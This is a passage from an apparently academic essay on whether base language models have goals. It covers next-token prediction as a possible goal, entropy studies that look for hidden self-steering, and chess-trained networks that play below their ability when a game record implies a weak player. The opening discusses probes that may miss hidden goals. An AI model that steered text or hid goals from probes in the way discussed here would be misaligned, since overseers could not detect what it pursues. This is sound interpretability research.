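$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.05$$

If the probe can't detect a goal, a positive result is no more likely when the goal is present than when it is absent, so the probability stays at 50 percent however many networks the experimenters test. The 5 percent also assumes that a pull that arose during pretraining would look like one the experimenters put there. The sadist is a reason to doubt that, because the same network stored one character's preferences where a probe for another's couldn't find them.

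## Whether predicting the next token is itself a goal

Any list of goals a network might have should include accurate prediction, which is the only candidate so far that doesn't change with the prompt. Whether a base model is continuing David's story, the monk's letters or a tide table, it assigns probabilities to the next token, and it usually does this well. If the network pursues accurate prediction as a goal, the constant-goal claim is true after all, and every base model has at least one goal.

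### Objective, function and goal

The claim that a base model "is trying to predict the next token" can refer to its training objective, its function or its goal.

The objective, log-loss, is part of the training procedure, and nothing computes it after training ends. A trained network that continues a castaway's diary, for example, gets no score for its predictions.

A thing's function is what it is there to do because of how it came about. Pumping blood is the heart's function because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. Training kept the changes to the weights that improved prediction, so prediction is the network's function in much the same sense.

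Under the working definition, a goal is an outcome that the outputs are organized to bring about. Something can have a function without having the matching goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of a monk who swears an oath of celibacy. Evolution shaped his brain for reproduction, but he uses it to decide never to reproduce. Someone doing a math problem also uses a brain shaped for reproduction, without thinking about reproduction.

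The essay applies this to language models. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude, a post-trained model, predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it tracks quantities such as its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating such curves. Training for prediction produced this mechanism, but the mechanism itself deals with line length. Astral Codex Ten uses the distinction against people who dismiss AI systems as "just" next-token predictors. The distinction is an equally good reason not to infer that a network has the goal of predicting from the way it was trained.

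Success at prediction doesn't show that a model has prediction as a goal either. A bathroom scale is usually accurate, but it doesn't aim at accuracy. If it did, it might refuse to weigh people who fidget, since their readings would be less accurate. Accuracy is a property of the scale's readings, not an end that the readings are a means to. To find out whether a base model has prediction as a goal, we need a case where the accurate output isn't the one that would lead to the lowest prediction error.

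### The proverb and the dream

Prediction could be a goal in two senses. A network with the *per-token goal* aims to give the next token the right probability, given the text so far. A network with the *whole-text goal* aims to keep its prediction error low over the whole text, including the part still to come. Both goals lead to the same outputs while the network has no influence on the text. But a network that writes the text can also reduce its error over the whole text by making the text easier to predict.

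Suppose the castaway's diary reaches a point where he will either quote a well-known proverb or describe a dream. Human authors choose the proverb 30 percent of the time. Once the proverb has begun, the rest of it is nearly certain, so the tokens after the fork add only 0.1 nats of log-loss in total. The tokens that describe the dream add 2.0 nats. The network can assign the proverb its true probability of 0.3 or exaggerate it to 0.9.

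If the network reports $q$ for the proverb and a human author has written the text, the expected cost at the fork is

$$-(0.3 \ln q + 0.7 \ln(1-q))$$

which is 0.611 nats for a report of 0.3 and 1.643 for a report of 0.9.

| Expected cost in nats | Reports 0.3 | Reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, at the fork | 0.611 | 1.643 |
| Human text, later | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Human text, total | 2.041 | 3.073 |
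| Network's own text, at the fork | 0.611 | 0.325 |
| Network's own text, later | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Network's own text, total | 2.041 | 0.615 |

In pretraining, the author has already chosen a branch, so the expected later loss is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.43 nats whatever probabilities the network assigns. Exaggerating one branch's probability therefore raises the total expected loss by about 1.03 nats.

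When the network writes its own text, the probability it assigns to the proverb determines how often the castaway quotes it. Exaggerating that probability cuts the expected later loss from 1.43 to 0.29. It also lowers the loss at the fork, because the proverb now comes up as often as the network predicted. A network with the whole-text goal would do best to assign the proverb a probability of 1, which would bring the total loss down to 0.1 nats, and its castaways would always quote the proverb. A network with the per-token goal would still assign it 0.3.

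Pretraining therefore gives a network no incentive to steer, as G. and Lindsey note in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026). The network could still have the whole-text goal, since training can produce things it didn't reward. But a network that steered everywhere would predict every human-written document less accurately, so training should remove the steering. The exception is a network that steers only in its own text, which would have to distinguish that text from other people's.

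G. and Lindsey looked for signs that OLMo-3 32B, a model with public copies from several stages of training, could recognize its own text. They measured the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is confident. The base model was no more confident when it read its own text than when it read text from other models. It may still have recognized its own text without becoming more confident, but the result is some evidence against hidden steering.

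### How to catch a network steering

Experimenters could test for steering as they would for a pull toward survival, by comparing the network's predictions with what human authors write. They would use forks in unpublished writing where some branches lead to more predictable text than others. A network that steers would overestimate the probability of the easier branch, and by more when the difference in predictability was larger. The experimenters should repeat the test on forks in text the network wrote itself, where steering would make its later predictions easier.

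Nobody appears to have published this test for a base model. Several researchers have come close by measuring whether a network's text becomes easier for the network to predict as the text goes on. If a model is well calibrated, the entropy of its predictions on its own text should match its log-loss on human text. If the model were steering its text to be easier to predict, the entropy would be lower.

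*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this in GPT-2 and an older kind of network, and found that the entropy rose as the generated text got longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Their log-loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy on their own text kept rising. For articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

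This is the opposite of what steering would produce. Cao and colleagues attribute it to accumulating errors. The network occasionally samples a rare token, which makes the text unlike anything in its training data, and its next predictions become less certain. These errors could mask a weak tendency toward easily predicted text, so the result is mainly evidence against strong steering.

G. and Lindsey found that entropy stayed roughly flat rather than rising when the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continued web text at a temperature of 1. They used only 20 continuations at each temperature and a different kind of text, which may explain the disagreement. At lower temperatures the entropy fell because of the sampling procedure. A low temperature keeps picking unsurprising tokens, and the network becomes more confident after each one, which could be mistaken for steering. An earlier paper, *Do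 Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019), illustrates the same problem. Methods that look for the most probable text made GPT-2 repeat itself with growing confidence, but with ordinary sampling its stories were more surprising to it than human ones. This is another reason to sample at a temperature of 1.

There is a further trap. Cao and colleagues describe a way to make a model's text more stable that amounts to adding a steering rule:

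$$\tilde p(y) \propto \exp\{(1+\alpha)\log p(y) - \alpha H(y)\}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the network's probability for a token, $H(y)$ is the entropy of everything that would follow it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Applying this to the diary with $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability of the proverb from 0.30 to 0.55. The rule would be impractical because it needs separate models to estimate the future entropy of each candidate token. But Cao and colleagues prove that, if those estimates are good and $\alpha$ is well chosen, the adjustment doesn't increase log-loss on human text.

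That seems to conflict with the table, where exaggerating made predictions worse. But in the diary, 0.3 was the true probability. If a network wrongly assigned 0.2, a nudge toward the proverb would be a correction. Real networks make such mistakes, so a slight lean toward predictable branches could simply improve their predictions. The test therefore has to compare the network with human authors.

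### What post-training changes

Post-trained models write text that they can predict easily. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that when models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback predict their own text, the most likely token has an average probability of nearly 0.9. The paper proposes that this training concentrates probability on text the model can predict. G. and Lindsey found that the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, compared with 1.74 on web text.

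Some of a post-trained model's extra confidence on its own text comes from settling on a subject in advance. When G. and Lindsey asked the post-trained model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, it chose the same few foods across 50 samples. The base model's choices were much more varied. In OLMo-3, the extra confidence appeared at the first stage of post-training, but only in the Assistant's replies. Later stages extended it to other formats.

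None of this shows that a post-trained model aims at predictability. Developers reward replies that people like, and a model that consistently gives one kind of reply will predict its own text well as a side effect. For base models, the comparison mainly suggests that steering seen in a chatbot may not have been there before post-training.

### The per-token goal

A base model that never steers text could still have the goal of predicting each next token well. Neither entropy data nor any other behavioral test can show whether it does, because the only way to pursue that goal is to output the right probabilities, and a network that merely predicts well outputs the same ones. The formal measure of goal-directedness doesn't help either, because it gives any predictable system the maximum score for some goal about its own outputs.

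G. and Lindsey found states inside the network that track how surprising the latest token was, given what the network had predicted. Pushing the activations toward high surprise made the next prediction less certain, and pushing them toward low surprise made it more certain. This worked whether the directions used to push the activations came from the base model or the post-trained one.

A state that tracks how badly the last prediction went and changes the next one seems closer to a belief than a desire, though it is roughly what we might look for in a system that cares about predicting well. Surprising text is often followed by more surprising text, so a good forecaster should become less certain after a surprise. The state adjusts the forecast to fit the text and, in these experiments, does nothing to steer the text toward what was predicted.

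### Predictors and characters

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a person is a different task from being that person. Suppose someone makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no skill, since any word would have done, but it would be remarkable for a predictor that has seen the first three words to give "mongo" a probability of 20 percent. Its log-loss on that word would be 1.6 nats, compared with 10.8 if it spread the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens.

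The same goes for mistakes. David can misspell a word in his reference for Linda without knowing it, but a network has to predict which mistake he would make. Yudkowsky compares the network to an actress who plays an error-prone person correctly without being error-prone herself. He concludes that the training task is different from being a human, and harder.

This is a good reason not to treat prediction as a character's goal. David wants a promotion and has no interest in what his next word will be. If anything has the goal of predicting, it must be the network or one of its runs.

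The title of Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes a claim about what these networks are, but his examples describe the task they are trained on. Readers raised this in the comments. One called it a retreat from a bold claim (GPTs are predictors) to a safe one (their training task is prediction). Another objected that human brains also learn by predicting their senses, and that one can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function "would like". Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who think a system trained on human text can't acquire abilities that humans lack. His argument works for that purpose, but it doesn't settle whether a network pursues prediction as a goal.

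### The agent that moves the balls

In *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, Robert_AIZI (2023) suggested that a language model might be a collection of characters with no real self behind them, and asked for evidence of a goal that the model works toward across all of them.

A commenter named Ronny answered with a thought experiment about an agent that loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws. By arranging the balls carefully at the start, we could make them simulate someone who wants to take over the world of balls, or someone who only wants a pint of chocolate ice cream. Whichever character the balls simulate, the agent's only goal is for them to obey the laws. Ronny thought that a language model has "something like a goal", probably close to predicting the next token, though he doubted that current models are enough like minds to divide into goals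 and beliefs.

The example shows that one constant goal could underlie many changing ones, but not that a base model has such a goal, because the example assumes an agent who loves physics. If we saw only the balls, we would have no reason to assume there was an agent, since the laws of physics alone would predict every movement.

Robert_AIZI replied that training a network to predict doesn't give it the goal of predicting. He wrote that the network only carries out its calculations, so we needn't worry that it will try to make its own predictions easier. Entropy measurements of base models from other research are consistent with this.

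Another commenter thought that the two sides were using "goal" differently. Some people mean only that the network's behavior results in good predictions. He meant an internal representation that the network compares with what it perceives and uses to make decisions. Robert_AIZI accepted the distinction and agreed that prediction describes the behavior of the whole network, but added that this description is too general to answer questions such as whether the network is safe.

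This distinction resolves much of the dispute. In the behavioral sense, calling prediction the network's goal just restates what the network does, which hardly anyone denies. The claim about mechanism is substantive, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it.

### Frankish's chat game

An interpretationist could object that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts its outputs well, even if the goal has no mechanism of its own. In *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) takes this approach to give language models the benefit of the doubt, and asks what single aim could explain what they write.

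He tested ChatGPT 3.5, a post-trained model, with questions about the novelist Balzac. It said that Balzac married in Berdychiv. It then said that he wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could predict these answers only by attributing to the model a belief about where the wedding took place. (In another trial, it said Paris.)

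Beliefs don't lead to action without a desire. Frankish sees no grounds for saying that a chatbot wants to inform or comfort anyone, because it has no needs that communication could satisfy. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves make sense if we attribute to it only a desire to play chess. He proposes that a chatbot wants only to play the "chat game", which requires replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules for one session, for instance by asking for fiction.

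In a footnote, Frankish considers whether the model's aim could be to predict the next word instead. He allows that more than one interpretation may fit a system, but he thinks this one would be almost useless. To predict the model's answers about Balzac from it, we would have to attribute to the model very detailed beliefs about which words follow which, and he thinks that would effectively be taking the design stance.

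His objection to prediction as a goal applies unchanged to base models, but the chat game doesn't fit them. A base model will continue the lines of a liar, a bore or someone who refuses to answer, and cooperative replies are wrong in those texts. Broadening the game to "continue the document in a fitting way" would add nothing to what we can already infer about the miser and the monk from how such stories usually go. Even if we know that a base model "wants" to predict the next token, we still have to think about misers to work out what the miser will do.

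## A network trained on chess games, and why the tests disagree

These tests are much easier to apply to chess than to a castaway's diary, because the rules define winning, a chess program can evaluate each move, and ratings measure how strong the human players were. Several researchers have trained networks only to continue records of chess games. These networks are base models, but they were trained only on chess games, so applying the results to general language models requires some caution.

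### Learning chess from the records

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict the next character. They never received the rules or a picture of the board.

The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. It scored 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win, against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, which has an Elo rating of about 1300. (Elo measures playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent.) Karvonen also checked 100 of the network's games against the training data. By the tenth turn every game was new, so the network wasn't just repeating old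 games.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained similar networks on games by weaker players, with ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. When they sampled at a temperature close to 0, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500, better than any player in their training games. The network capped at 1500 didn't surpass its cap.

Newer predictors play better than these. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network with 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. In 200-game matches, it scored 72 percent against Karvonen's larger network and 89 percent against the *Transcendence* network capped at 1500. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) also builds on small networks that take only the game record as input and don't search ahead. The networks from the two 2024 studies are now mostly of historical interest as chess programs,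 but the studies are still useful here because they examined the activations of networks trained on game records alone.

### Does it play to win?

When Karvonen's network plays White, Stockfish supplies Black's moves, so the network can't make the game easier by writing weak moves for Black. Each reply from Stockfish changes the obstacles, and the network keeps finding decent moves in positions that nobody has reached before. The network therefore does fairly well on the single-prompt behavioral test when the outcome being tested is a win for White.

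Making winning moves doesn't show that the network aims to win. Nearly everyone in the training data was trying to win, so a good predictor of their moves will make winning moves too. *Transcendence* reports that a network trained on players rated up to 1000 plays at 1500, which might seem to show that it has picked up their goal and pursues it better than they did.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues have a simpler explanation. At a temperature of 1, a perfect predictor plays as if each move came from a randomly chosen player in its training data. They prove that its average result can't be better than the best player's if every player is equally likely to supply the move. A low temperature works like a majority vote, which the good move wins if weak players often agree on it but make different mistakes.

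Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position. The table shows how often a perfect predictor would play it, depending on what the other 60 percent do.

| What the other players do | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make six different mistakes, 10 percent each | 40% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| All fall for the same trap | 40% | 31% | nearly 0% |

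Lowering the temperature makes the most popular move more likely, even if it is bad. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment, this raised Stockfish's estimate of the network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, mostly because of large gains in a few positions. But a network trying to win should also avoid popular moves that lead into traps it can recognize. Checking its moves in such positions would be a better test of whether it has a goal than its rating, but there seem to be no published results of this kind.

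### When the record implies a weak player

Karvonen also tested the networks on games that began with 20 random moves. The larger network's score against Stockfish fell from 69.6 percent to 16.7 percent. (The 69.6 differs from the earlier 64 because he limited Stockfish in a different way.)

One explanation is that strange positions are hard to play. Another is that the network predicts bad moves because such an opening makes the game look like one between weak players. Karvonen had trained a probe to predict from the network's activations whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050, and it classified 99.4 percent of the randomly opened games as low-skill.

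He then averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". The table gives the larger network's score when he added this vector to its activations or subtracted it from them.

| Start of the game | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
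| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In games with a random opening, adding the vector multiplied the network's score by 2.6. Karvonen added the same vector in every position, so it could hardly have added any knowledge of chess. The network must already have been able to play better than it did.

Everitt and colleagues' measure compares a system's score with the best score its abilities allow. If we assume that random moves would score about 0 against Stockfish, and treat the score with the added vector as the network's best, its goal-directedness toward winning is 69.6 / 72.3, or 0.96, in ordinary games, but only 16.7 / 43.2, or 0.39, after a random opening. Both figures are upper limits, since the network may have abilities that the vector didn't bring out. A network that aimed to win regardless of what the game record looked like would have used its ability in both cases.

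*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) later supported this with a network called Allie, trained on records of 91 million games that each began with the players' ratings. Against human opponents rated around 1100, Allie performed at 1134 when the researchers gave it the opponent's rating as its own. When they gave it a rating of 2500 and always took its most likely move, it performed at 1799 against the same level of opponent. The researchers changed both the rating and the sampling, so the rating may not explain the whole gap. Still, Allie could have won many more games in the first setting with the same weights. Allie also learned to predict who would win and how long a player would think, so it isn't purely a next-move predictor.

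Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied what happens inside a network when it imitates a weak player. Their network, Maia-2, predicts human moves from the board and the players' ratings, not from a game record. They chose positions in which it predicted a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Then they trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96 percent accurate at every rating, so Maia-2 still represented threats when it predicted that weak players would overlook them.

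Jiao and colleagues next retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which turns the final activations into a move. In the lowest rating group, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. It still reached 80.0 percent when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. So the activations for a weak player contained most of the information needed to find the best move, at least in these positions, which they had selected because Maia-2 could solve them at high ratings. The unaltered Maia-2 computes the same activations but predicts the weak player's mistake, which is what its training rewarded.

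### When the record implies a losing player

A weak player normally still wants to win, so a record that implies defeat would be a more informative test. Allie provides some evidence because its vocabulary includes resignation. It resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the human player did and in only 0.1 percent of those where the human played on. A network whose only goal was winning would never resign, because playing on gives the opponent a chance to blunder, but a predictor of human players should resign about when they do. The figures depend partly on the researchers' rule, which counted a resignation only if Allie also predicted an almost certain loss.

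In the records that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used, the result comes after the last move, so the network has to predict the moves without it. Experimenters could instead train a network on records that begin with the result, prompt it with a loss for White, and see whether White plays worse. No such chess experiment seems to have been published. The closest published work may be *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022), which trained a network to fill in missing moves in the simpler game of Nim. A marker before each missing move indicated which player was making it or that it was a winning move.

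Even if White did play worse, the reason could be unclear. Badanin fine-tuned the CHSM8 network to follow descriptions of a playing style, such as attacking the king at all costs and sacrificing material. He warns that when this prompt lowers the network's rating, the cause could be either faithful attacking play or bad play. With a prompt that predicts a loss for White, experimenters could look at positions where White can give checkmate in one move. A player who wants to lose will avoid the checkmate every time, but a poor player will sometimes find it.

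### Does "White wants to win" predict the moves?

The *Transcendence* data allow a rough intentional-stance test. At a temperature of 1, the network trained on games by players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 22.6 percent of the time, one of its top three 44.0 percent, and one of its top five 56.3 percent.

Suppose that there are 30 legal moves in each position. Guessing at random then costs $\ln 30$, or 3.40 nats a move. The description "the player wants to win but often misjudges the position" can use the frequencies above, treating the second and third choices as equally likely, and likewise the fourth and fifth and the remaining 25. Its cost is

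$$-\left(0.226 \ln 0.226 + 0.214 \ln \frac{0.214}{2} + 0.123 \ln \frac{0.123}{2} + 0.437 \ln \frac{0.437}{25}\right) = 2.93$$

nats a move. It saves about 0.48 nats, so after ten moves the odds typically favor it over random guessing by more than 100 to 1.

This supports attributing the goal to the player whose turn it is, but not to the network. The same network predicts Black's moves, and if it wanted White to win, it should predict bad moves for Black. Training would not have encouraged that, since the people playing Black in the records were also trying to win. Karvonen trained his board probes to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces, from the point of view of the side to move, and they recovered the board position almost perfectly. So the network's activations seem to describe the board from the point of view of whichever player it is predicting.

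The network could also be described as playing like a human of the strength implied by the game record, which is a serious alternative to saying that it has a goal of winning. No published study seems to have compared how well the two descriptions predict a network's moves. They should agree in most positions, because people play chess to win. They differ where people resign or where the record implies a weak player, and the results from Allie and from Karvonen's random openings fit the human-player description better than a goal of winning at full strength.

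Experimenters could test whether a network still favors White by letting it write both sides of many games and counting the results. In Badanin's training data, White won 49.1 percent of games and Black won 44.7 percent, with the rest drawn. A network trained on those games and sampled at a temperature of 1 should produce similar figures. If White won 55 percent of 10,000 games, chance couldn't explain the gap, but a mistake in how the network predicts Black's moves might. No such count seems to have been published.

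### A state for skill, but not yet one for winning

Karvonen's most accurate board probe identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with about 75 percent for a probe on an untrained network. The skill probe was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network of the same size.

He then found a piece that the network was about to move and removed it from the board represented in the network's activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. After this edit, 92.0 percent of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5 percent for the unaltered network. The network therefore uses this internal board to choose its moves.

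The skill vector also changes the moves, but it changes how well the network plays without giving it a different goal. Similarly, someone who suddenly forgets how to play chess may want to win as much as before.

The improvement after random openings is stronger evidence for the skill vector than the fall from 69.6 to 11.9 percent, because almost any damage to a network will make it lose, while random damage rarely improves its play. Karvonen did check that over 98 percent of the weakened network's moves remained legal, but he doesn't report a control using a random vector of the same length, which would have been useful.

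*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why such controls matter. It examines a larger chess network trained on an engine's judgments instead of human games. Changing the activations along a direction for pinned pieces altered the network's evaluation of positions but seldom its recommended move. A control direction for a related concept changed the evaluations even more. An intervention can therefore change an internal quantity a lot with little effect on what the system does.

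Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mapped their network's activations and found that positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together. They didn't test the effect of altering those activations. Even if the network tracks who is ahead, that would be more like a belief than a desire, since a player who wants to lose also needs to know who is ahead.

Antichess, a variant in which a player wins by losing all of their pieces, would make a better test. Experimenters could train a network on records of both games and look for a direction in the activations that separates the two. If adding that direction in an ordinary game made White give away pieces skillfully, they would have found a state that determines what the player is trying to do. The direction would still have to work the same way for Black, and the state would depend on which game the record shows instead of favoring one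 outcome everywhere. No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind either.

### The verdicts

The table shows the tests applied to a network like Karvonen's, with a win for White as the outcome. "No test found" means there seems to be no published experiment for that step.

| Test | The network | One run | White, as a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral, ordinary record | Undecided: one kind of record can't show what holds for all | Passes: it keeps finding good moves against Stockfish | Passes: these are White's moves |
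| Behavioral, changed record | Fails: it plays below its ability when the record implies weak players | Doesn't apply: a new record starts a new run | Probably passes: a weak White may still be trying to win. No test found with a White who wants to lose |
| Intentional-stance | Fails: a wish for White to win would predict bad moves for Black | Depends: it passes if Stockfish plays Black, but not if the run contains both sides | Beats random guessing, but is hard to separate from "people of this strength play like this" |
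| Representational | No test found for a state that favors White in every record | Unproven: states for the board and skill steer the moves, but neither stands for winning | Unproven: the skill state fits the player in the record. No test found for a state of wanting to win |

The conclusion that the network fails the intentional-stance test is an inference from how it learned to play both sides, rather than a published measurement. The evidence that it fails on the changed record is stronger, because Karvonen's skill vector shows that the network had the ability.

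### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from applying the tests to different bearers of goals. Someone who watches the network beat Stockfish may conclude that it wants to win, while someone who watches it throw away a game after a random opening may conclude that it doesn't care. They can both be right if the first is describing White and the second is describing the network. White and Black each pursue a win under nearly every record, which fits the varying-goal claim but doesn't support the constant-goal claim.

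Two tests can also disagree about the same bearer because they cover different circumstances. The network seems to use nearly all of its ability to win in ordinary games, but less than half after random openings. Both figures are correct, but an average over them would depend on the mix of games, as it did with the misers and monks. Hardly anyone begins a game with 20 random moves, so a test that used records from Lichess would show little sign of the problem.

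The tests also differ in whether they require a particular mechanism. The philosopher Ned Block's classic illustration, in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed length of time. Their machine looks up what the two speakers have said so far and gives the next line from the list. It could converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own and displayed only the programmers' intelligence.

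We can build the same machine for chess. For every possible game record, a table lists the probabilities that Karvonen's network would give for the next character. The table plays exactly like the network, so it gets the same result on every behavioral test. "The player wants to win" predicts the table's moves as well as it predicts the network's, so the table also gets the same result on an intentional-stance test. But the table has no internal board or estimate of skill, so it fails any representational test.

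Nobody could build this table. Karvonen's records have up to 1,023 characters from an alphabet of 32, which allows $32^{1023}$, or about $10^{1540}$, full-length strings. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of those strings aren't legal chess games, but there are still far too many legal games to list.

This limits what the thought experiment tells us about real networks. With 50 million parameters, Karvonen's network can't have stored an answer for every game, so its good play in new positions is evidence that it computes something about the board. The probes confirm that it does. Its good play isn't evidence that it contains a state for wanting to win. The thought experiment can still show that two systems with identical outputs may differ inside, and people who agree on every fact about the outputs may disagree about whether that difference matters.

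### Should whole-system behavior decide?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend attributing beliefs, desires and goals to language models based on what the whole system does. Their example is ChatGPT, a post-trained model. They start with simple observations, such as that it understands a question about the capital of France, and infer what else must be true of it from the connections between mental states. If it answers the question, for instance, it presumably has a belief about France. They say this approach doesn't depend on functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do.

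The best argument for Cappelen and Dever's approach is that we treat every other mind this way. We attribute goals to children and crows without knowing much about their brains, and most of us would be reluctant to stop if a neuroscientist told us that a brain is only a network of electrical signals. Cappelen and Dever call the corresponding mistake about AI the "just an X" fallacy. Someone correctly describes a language model as predicting text, then concludes that it is just a text predictor. But Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, the fact that Karvonen's network predicts characters doesn't rule out that it wants to win.

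They also warn against treating poor performance as proof that a mind is absent, because people who reason badly or remember things that never happened still have minds. This is a good reason not to conclude from White's blunders that White doesn't want to win. The warning is less help to someone who attributes the goal to the network, because the network's losses after random openings aren't just poor performance. It could have played much better and didn't.

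The main difficulty with applying their approach to base models is that we can't tell from the whole system's behavior which part of it has the goal. When the chess network writes both sides of a game, we can observe White attacking as easily as Black defending. Either these observations are about the whole system, in which case it wants both players to win, or they are about the players, and we can't infer from them what the network wants.

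### Should internal structure decide?

Those who require internal structure, as many representationalists do, can appeal to Block's machine. If a list of answers can produce the same behavior as a mind, behavior can't be what makes something a mind. They can also argue, as MacDermott and colleagues did, that findings about a network's internals may hold up better in new situations. For example, intervening with the skill vector showed that the network could play many unusual positions much better than its losses after random openings suggested.

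The main objection is that it is hard to say which structure a goal requires without relying on behavior. Researchers call a direction in the activations a skill vector because adding it makes the network play better. They would call another direction a desire to win only if it directed the network's moves toward winning. If an alien creature pursued food and avoided danger as intelligently as we do, but had nothing in its head that resembled a stored goal, most people would sooner revise their theory of goals than deny that it wanted to eat. Defenders can reply that they require only some organized process, not one like ours. This requirement would rule out Block's list, but the chess network would meet it, and that wouldn't show what, if anything, the network wants.

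### Should the purpose decide?

Another position is that the right test depends on why someone is asking. A chess coach preparing a student to play against the network should treat it as an opponent who is trying to win, because this is the quickest way to anticipate its moves. A programmer who plans to use it in positions unlike those in ordinary games needs to know what it does when the game record changes. Neither kind of evidence is enough to settle whether the network could be disappointed by losing, and what happens inside it matters much more for that question.

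The argument for this position is that these people need different information, so a single verdict would mislead at least one of them. The coach would be worse off believing that the opponent has no goals, and the programmer would be worse off believing that the network always tries to win. The position also fits how scientists use other models. An engineer can treat a river as a smooth fluid and a chemist can treat it as molecules, and neither is wrong.

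One objection is that whether something has a goal shouldn't depend on what anyone wants to know. We wouldn't say that a suspect's intent to kill depends on whether the prosecution or the defense is asking. People could also choose the test that suits them. A company could cite the games against Stockfish to advertise its network as a determined opponent, and cite the random openings if someone worried that the network was too determined.

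It partly answers this objection to say that people with different purposes ask different questions, but the answer to each question doesn't depend on who is asking. The coach asks whether White's moves pursue a win in ordinary games, and the programmer asks whether the network's outputs do so under every record. A company that cites only one of these answers leaves out relevant evidence. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the network really wants to win, regardless of any use for the answer. That person still has to decide whether Block's machine would want to win, which no experiment on chess networks can settle.
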